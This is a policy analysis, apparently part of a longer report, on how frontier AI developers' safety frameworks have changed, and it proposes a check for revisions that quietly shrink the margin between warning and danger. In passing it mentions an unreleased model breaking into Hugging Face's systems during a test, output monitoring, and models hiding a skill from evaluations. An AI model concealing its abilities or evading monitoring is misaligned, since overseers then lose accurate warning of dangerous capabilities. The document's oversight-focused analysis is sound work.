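In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned for a safety buffer before each critical level but did not give the buffer's size. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) contains neither the sixfold nor the three-month figure. According to Rijo, the company's log lists six changes in that edition. None mentions these figures, so they were presumably removed earlier. An alert threshold now signals that a model may reach a critical level "in the foreseeable future", which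 could mean weeks or years.

Google DeepMind provides for testing more often or adjusting its alert thresholds if the pace of progress suggests that its safety buffer is "no longer adequate". This is useful because faster progress uses up a buffer sooner. But the company does not define an adequate buffer, so outsiders cannot tell when it should do either.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards. The change came between its August report that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the biology warning threshold and its November report that Gemini 3 Pro had not. Focusing a definition on the worst harms tends to raise the capability level that counts as dangerous, so a model may cause lesser but still serious harm before it reaches any threshold.

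The Tracked Capability Levels added in April 2026 partly fill this gap. Rijo reports two. One covers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the same attackers as the critical level, those with low to medium resources, but the harm would be significant rather than severe. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, belongs to the part of the framework on AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions. The company applies safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm.

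A model will usually be able to help with a smaller attack before it can help with a catastrophic one, so Google's tracked levels should make the company act earlier. But they don't replace a warning threshold. A model that reaches the tracked level for weapons can help cause significant harm, but reaching that level doesn't show how much more the model would have to improve before it could help cause severe harm. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have no tracked level. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed the critical and tracked levels for weapons separately.

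Google DeepMind's critical level for speeding up AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past. This defines the level by something that has already happened, whereas Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects. A company that waited to confirm that a model had reached Google DeepMind's level would have no time left to prepare, so all the advance notice has to come from the alert threshold.

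Google DeepMind has also stopped treating autonomy as a separate category of danger. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists autonomy among the four areas that the first version covered. None of the five critical levels in version 3.1 deals with autonomy on its own. Anthropic similarly gave less weight to autonomous replication over the same period.

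In version 3.1, the company relaxed parts of the framework but raised the security it recommends at the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, to protect models against insiders as well as outside criminals. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for its own weapons level to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Stronger security may take longer to install, so a developer that raises its standard needs a longer buffer unless it starts work earlier.

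*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that version 3.1 was the only edition the company published without a press release. Google DeepMind did add a note about the tracked levels to its announcement of the previous version.

### OpenAI's two versions, and a third on the way

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was focusing on the most important risks, strengthening its requirements for reducing them, and giving clearer guidance on how it tests models and makes decisions.

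A critic in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepted that the two lower levels did little in practice, because every model was at least Low and OpenAI could release one rated Medium. But the critic thought the four ratings had helped people place a model on a scale from no danger to critical danger.

The criticism is fair, but the change probably did not shrink a working buffer. A warning threshold has to trigger a response, and a Medium rating did not stop a release. Outsiders could, however, see from the rating that a model had moved closer to High. In the 2025 version, OpenAI already requires safeguards before release at the first named level.

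*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical analysis, points out that the 2025 version gives no details of the capability tests and does not specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. The framework leaves the choice of safeguards to the company's leaders, who can reject the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees their decision.

With only two levels, High had to serve as the warning for Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. The company now believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had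 a warning, but it could have used the time better if its framework had specified the Critical safeguards in advance.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company wanted to update the document, most of which dated from 2023, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

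*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. A safety buffer is meant to allow for such errors. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that examines all the text a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, and paused such training for about two weeks.

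Continuous monitoring can catch some problems months before the next scheduled test. But it detects only what a model does, and a model may have a dangerous ability that it does not use during training, so OpenAI would still need capability tests and a buffer.

OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for approving changes. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the 2025 version was apparently still in force three months after a model first reached its highest level.

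## How to recognize a revision that narrows the buffer

A developer can narrow its safety buffer through a few small edits to its framework without mentioning the buffer. To detect this, a screener can list the same five items for the old and new frameworks, test one model with both frameworks' methods, and recalculate the remaining margin. This check is a new proposal. It borrows the separation of limits from methods from the nuclear rules and adds steps for models that keep growing. As in nuclear screening, its only purpose is to determine whether a change needs a full review.

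### Five items to compare

Tracking the five items from version to version is easier than comparing frameworks line by line, which is nearly useless after a complete rewrite. The screener marks each item as unchanged, moved towards danger, moved away from danger, or no longer stated. An item has moved towards danger if a model can now become more capable before the developer has to act.

| Item | Moved towards danger if | Invented example |
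|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability level | A model must be able to do more to count as dangerous | "Helps a beginner" becomes "replaces an expert" |
| Warning threshold | The warning comes at a higher capability | The pass mark rises from 30% to 40% |
| Evaluation interval | A model can grow more between tests | Tests at every fourfold increase become tests at every fivefold increase |
| Test method | The same model looks weaker | Five attempts per task become one |
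| Response time | The developer needs longer, or keeps training while it responds | Training now continues after a warning |

Some edits could go under two headings. A higher pass mark, for example, changes both the threshold and the way testers read a score. The screener can put it under either heading, as long as they count it only once.

Any change to the dangerous capability level, up or down, should go to review. Suppose a developer puts the dangerous level at 60 units of effective compute and the warning threshold at 10. If it then decides that danger begins at 120 units, its stated buffer grows from sixfold to twelvefold, although no model has become safer. If it instead lowers the dangerous level to 30 units because attackers turn out to need less help, it is being more careful, but its buffer shrinks to threefold until it also lowers the warning threshold.

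If the old version required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and the new one requires them "regularly", the developer may be testing more often or less often. Marking the interval as unchanged would reward the developer for deleting the number. The right mark is "no longer stated", and the screener can then ask the developer for the interval. Even without an answer, the screener can work out the longest interval that the buffer permits. With a sixfold buffer, an interval longer than sixfold would allow a model to cross the whole buffer between tests.

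Vaguer wording should be marked the same way. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had changed its definition of faster AI research, which had given a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example, to refer only to "historical rates". They also found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several of its promises. Neither edit proves that the company became less careful, but readers can no longer tell what it will do.

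The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards by amending a footnote.

### Testing one model by both methods

For most changes of test method, a screener cannot tell from the text alone whether the change narrows the buffer. The developer should therefore test the same model with both the old and new methods, as nuclear engineers do when they compare two calculation methods on the same plant conditions. If the model appears further from the dangerous capability level under the new method, the change should go to review.

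In an invented example, the warning threshold is 30% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The two scores may not be directly comparable, since 25% on a hard test can be closer to the dangerous capability level than 40% on an easy one. A better comparison is to run both tests on a series of existing models and see which model first reaches the warning threshold on each.

| Model's effective compute | Old test | New test |
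|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 26% | 38% |
| 10 units | 30%, warning | 43% |
| 13 units | 36%, warning | 50%, warning |
| 16 units | 41%, warning | 56%, warning |

The warning comes at 10 units on the old test and at 13 on the new one, so it now comes 1.3 times later, even though every model scores higher on the new test, which might make it look more cautious. The models in the series need to be finished, or at least to have had the same later training.

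Chance can hide a real difference between methods, but comparing results task by task can help reveal it. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 tasks by both methods, and the model solves 32 by the old method and 25 by the new one. If the methods had used separate sets of tasks, a gap of seven could easily be luck. With the same tasks, the screener can check which ones the model solved by each method. Say it solved 24 by both, eight only by the old method and one only by the new one. If the methods were equally demanding, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would happen only about 4% of the time. The new method therefore probably makes the model look weaker, and with a pass mark of 30% it has removed a warning.

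Developers sometimes have good reason to replace a test quickly, such as when models begin to solve nearly all of it. They can still run the old test alongside the new one for a while, as Google did with its hacking challenges in November 2025.

### How small edits add up

The screener can now recalculate the remaining margin, which is the buffer divided by the evaluation interval. For example, a hypothetical developer expects danger at 60 units of effective compute and promises to pause training after a warning. Its first framework sets the warning at 10 units and requires tests at every fourfold increase. The second version requires tests at every fivefold increase, to give staff more time for careful elicitation. The third adopts the new test from the table above, which gives a warning at 13 units.

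| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold | 10 units | 10 units | 13 units |
| Buffer | 6x | 6x | 4.6x |
| Evaluation interval | 4x | 5x | 5x |
| Size of model at first warning, in the worst case | 40 units | 50 units | 65 units |
| Remaining margin | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Time left if effective compute grows 9x a year | 2.2 months | 1 month | None |
| Time left if it grows 81x a year | 1.1 months | 2 weeks | None |

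Under the third version, a model could be 8% past the dangerous capability level when a test first gives a warning. The developer had a plausible reason for each edit, and neither edit changed the dangerous level or the promise to pause.

A screener who compares each version only with the one before it could miss a buffer that narrows gradually. Suppose the rule is to refer any revision that cuts the remaining margin by at least 25% for full review. If the second version cuts the margin by 20% and the third cuts 23% of what remains, neither is referred, even though the margin is now 38% smaller than in the first version. The screener should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that had a full review, in which someone independent of its authors examined the evidence for all five items.

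Even if each cut is small, the margin may have been too small to begin with, so the screener should also refer any framework whose remaining margin does not cover the growth in effective compute during the response. If this developer kept training through a four-month response while effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would need a margin of about 2.1 times, and even the first version of its framework would fail.

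The same calculation helps when one edit widens the margin and another narrows it. Suppose the developer had instead shortened the original interval from fourfold to threefold and announced that it was testing more often, but had also adopted tests that gave a warning 1.5 times later. The buffer would fall from sixfold to fourfold and the remaining margin from 1.5 to 1.33, so the developer would have less room despite testing more often.

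The screener needs to use the current pace of progress, not the pace when the developer wrote the framework. Faster progress shortens the time a margin lasts, as in the last two rows of the table, and reduces the margin itself if the interval is in months. The calculation is therefore worth repeating whenever there is a new estimate of the pace, even if the framework has not changed.

### What the screener needs

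A screener can fill in some of the five items from the published frameworks alone. A marked-up version that shows the changes makes this faster, and anyone who saved the old text can make one. To judge a change of method, the screener also needs a test protocol that records the number and type of tasks, the attempts allowed, the model's tools, the elicitation effort and the pass mark. The screener also needs the same models' scores under both methods and some record of how long the developer has taken to respond to earlier warnings.

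Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. Detailed tasks about biological weapons could help an attacker, and published questions can leak into the training data of later models. But a company could publish both scores and describe how it ran the tests without revealing the questions.

The relevant promises may also be in more than one document. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it will deal separately with legal requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it. To comply with California's law, it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework with its own tiers for judging what models can do in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and sabotage. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its Preparedness Framework. A screener who follows only the better-known document could miss a change in the one written for regulators.

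### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

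These rules would help a screener learn that a framework has changed and what reason the company gives. They do not require the company to publish a marked-up version or test a model by both methods, and the section doesn't define "material". A company might decide that lengthening a test interval by a quarter is not a material change, and later decide the same about adopting a slightly later warning. In the invented example, the company would have made an overshoot possible without having to justify either edit.

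According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework could therefore satisfy this part of the law without giving a number for any of the five items. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related information, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

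New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, are almost word for word the same as California's, including the 30 days and the undefined "material modification". One difference is that a developer must describe its approach "in detail", which might make it harder to replace a number with a word like "regularly". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

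The European Union asks developers to disclose much more, but mostly in private. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a changelog for any framework update, with a version number, a date, and a description of how and why the framework changed. It makes no exception for small edits, so a reader of the changelogs could add up a series of them. A developer must give the European AI Office, which assesses compliance, access to the unredacted framework within five business days of approving an update.

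The table sets out which of the five items each set of rules covers.

| Item | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability level | Developers describe how they define their thresholds | Developers define measurable risk tiers |
| Warning threshold | Optional, since thresholds "may include" several tiers | Developers give details of their safety margin for each model |
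| Evaluation interval | No specific requirement | Developers describe and justify what triggers lighter tests between full assessments |
| Test method | Developers describe how they assess thresholds and publish summaries of results | Developers report the tasks, scoring, elicitation and all relevant results |
| Response time | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

All three omit the response time, which is a serious gap. The Code does require developers to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. But if a company expected to reach the next tier in five months and knew its safeguards would take six, the AI Office would see only the first figure unless it asked for the second.

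The Code also comes closest to requiring a comparison of methods. It requires developers to explain in their model reports how scores compare across versions of a model and across "evaluation settings". A developer could meet this requirement by comparing, for example, one attempt per task with five, without running the method from its previous framework. The AI Office would learn more if it also asked developers to run that earlier method.

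The public gets far less information than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. An outside researcher may therefore learn more about a revision from what developers disclose under California's weaker rules than from what they publish under the Code. An example framework by METR (2025), written to follow the Code, shows what a fuller public document could look like. It includes safety margins, a list of triggers for reassessment and a changelog.

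Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

The American rules may become stricter. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but by August 2026 it was arguing that the law should go further, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead over competitors. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report on whether a company had followed its framework, where the framework needed more clarity and detail, and whether the company's redactions were lawful. A company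 that followed a weakened framework would pass the compliance check, but the verifier could still object to an interval or threshold that had become vague.

### False alarms

The check will sometimes flag a revision that improves a framework. Suppose a model solves 32 of 100 tasks, just above the warning threshold of 30%. The developer then discovers that seven of the solved tasks had leaked into the model's training data. Without those seven, the model has solved 25 of 93 tasks, or 27%, which is below the threshold. The check flags the change for review because the new method places the same model further from danger, even though removing leaked tasks is plainly right.

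A reviewer could clear this case quickly by confirming the leak. The review is harder when a developer argues that the old threshold was too cautious. The new test alone is not enough to prove that, and even a trial in which novices still failed with the model's help would not show how far the model is from the dangerous capability level.

Too many false alarms could discourage developers from improving their tests, much as some nuclear operators gave up useful changes to avoid the amendment process. A developer can limit this harm by using the new test at once and continuing to act on warnings from the old one until the review ends. This takes extra staff time and computing power, but improvements don't have to wait for approval, and the developer cannot drop a warning just by changing the test.

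### Changes that leave no trace in the text

Comparing documents won't reveal a change in practice. If a company's framework never said how much time staff spend on elicitation, the company could halve that time and all five items would look the same. Conversely, a vaguer framework doesn't always mean weaker practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes.

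The interpretation of a framework can also change while its wording stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the High level for cyberattacks, and the group read OpenAI's framework as requiring certain safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. The company said this reading was wrong but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report, where it limited the cases in which the safeguards were necessary.

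OpenAI may have meant this all along, but comparing two versions of the framework would not have revealed it, because the clarification was in a different document. A screener should therefore fill in the five items again from each new model report and check whether they still match the framework. If one report describes five attempts per task and the next describes three, the test method has changed, regardless of the framework's wording.

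When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its rule on plant changes in 1999, one commenter wanted it to cover only changes that an operator had proposed, not "de facto" ones. Leaving out de facto changes would be a mistake for AI frameworks, because a developer can alter its tests far more easily than a nuclear operator can replace a pump.

The check relies on model reports describing the tests honestly and completely, which outsiders usually cannot confirm. It also fails if the old and new tests miss the same ability. For example, a model may hide a skill from both tests, and the matching scores would then give false reassurance.

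### If nobody can measure the buffer

Although no developer has shown that it can measure a buffer exactly, a screener can often tell whether a revision has narrowed or widened one, and even by what proportion, without knowing the capability level at which danger begins.

Let *D* be the unknown amount of effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, *W* the amount at which the test gives a warning, and *r* the evaluation interval. The remaining margin is *D* / (*W* × *r*). If the definition of danger has not changed, *D* is the same for both versions of the framework and cancels out when the screener divides the new margin by the old one:

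new margin / old margin = (old *W* × old *r*) / (new *W* × new *r*)

For the first and third versions in the example, this gives (10 × 4) / (13 × 5), or 0.62, so the margin has shrunk by 38% regardless of the capability level at which danger begins. The developer can find both values of *W* by testing models it already has, and both values of *r* are in the frameworks.

How much this matters depends on *D*. If danger begins at 600 units rather than 60, the margin has fallen from 15 to 9.2, and the developer still has plenty of room. If it begins at 30 units, an overshoot was possible even under the first version. The check can therefore show that a developer has given up part of its buffer, but a full review is needed to determine whether the remaining buffer is large enough.

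If the developer has redefined the dangerous level, *D* no longer cancels out, and even the direction of the change may be unclear. A new definition may also require more of a model in one respect and less in another, as Anthropic's did when it rewrote its higher weapons level in May 2026. Experts might still agree on which definition a model would meet first, but they would be relying on judgement.

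It can also be unclear whether a revision narrows or widens the buffer when the old and new tests measure different skills. Suppose the old test measures skill at fixing failed experiments and the new one measures skill at planning experiments. A model could trigger a warning on either test without triggering one on the other. Whether the revision makes the warning for the next model come earlier or later then depends on which skill improves faster.

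If a new test is so hard that every existing model scores zero on it, nobody can tell what capability level will trigger its warning. When the strongest of those models has already triggered the old test, the screener at least knows that the new warning comes at a higher capability level, though not how much higher. When no model has triggered either test, the screener can't tell from the results which warning would come first.

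In all these cases the screener should record the change as unknown and refer it for review. A regulator with legal powers can demand the missing protocols or order new tests. An outside researcher without such powers can still publish the comparison with the gaps marked, so that the developer has to either fill them in or visibly decline.
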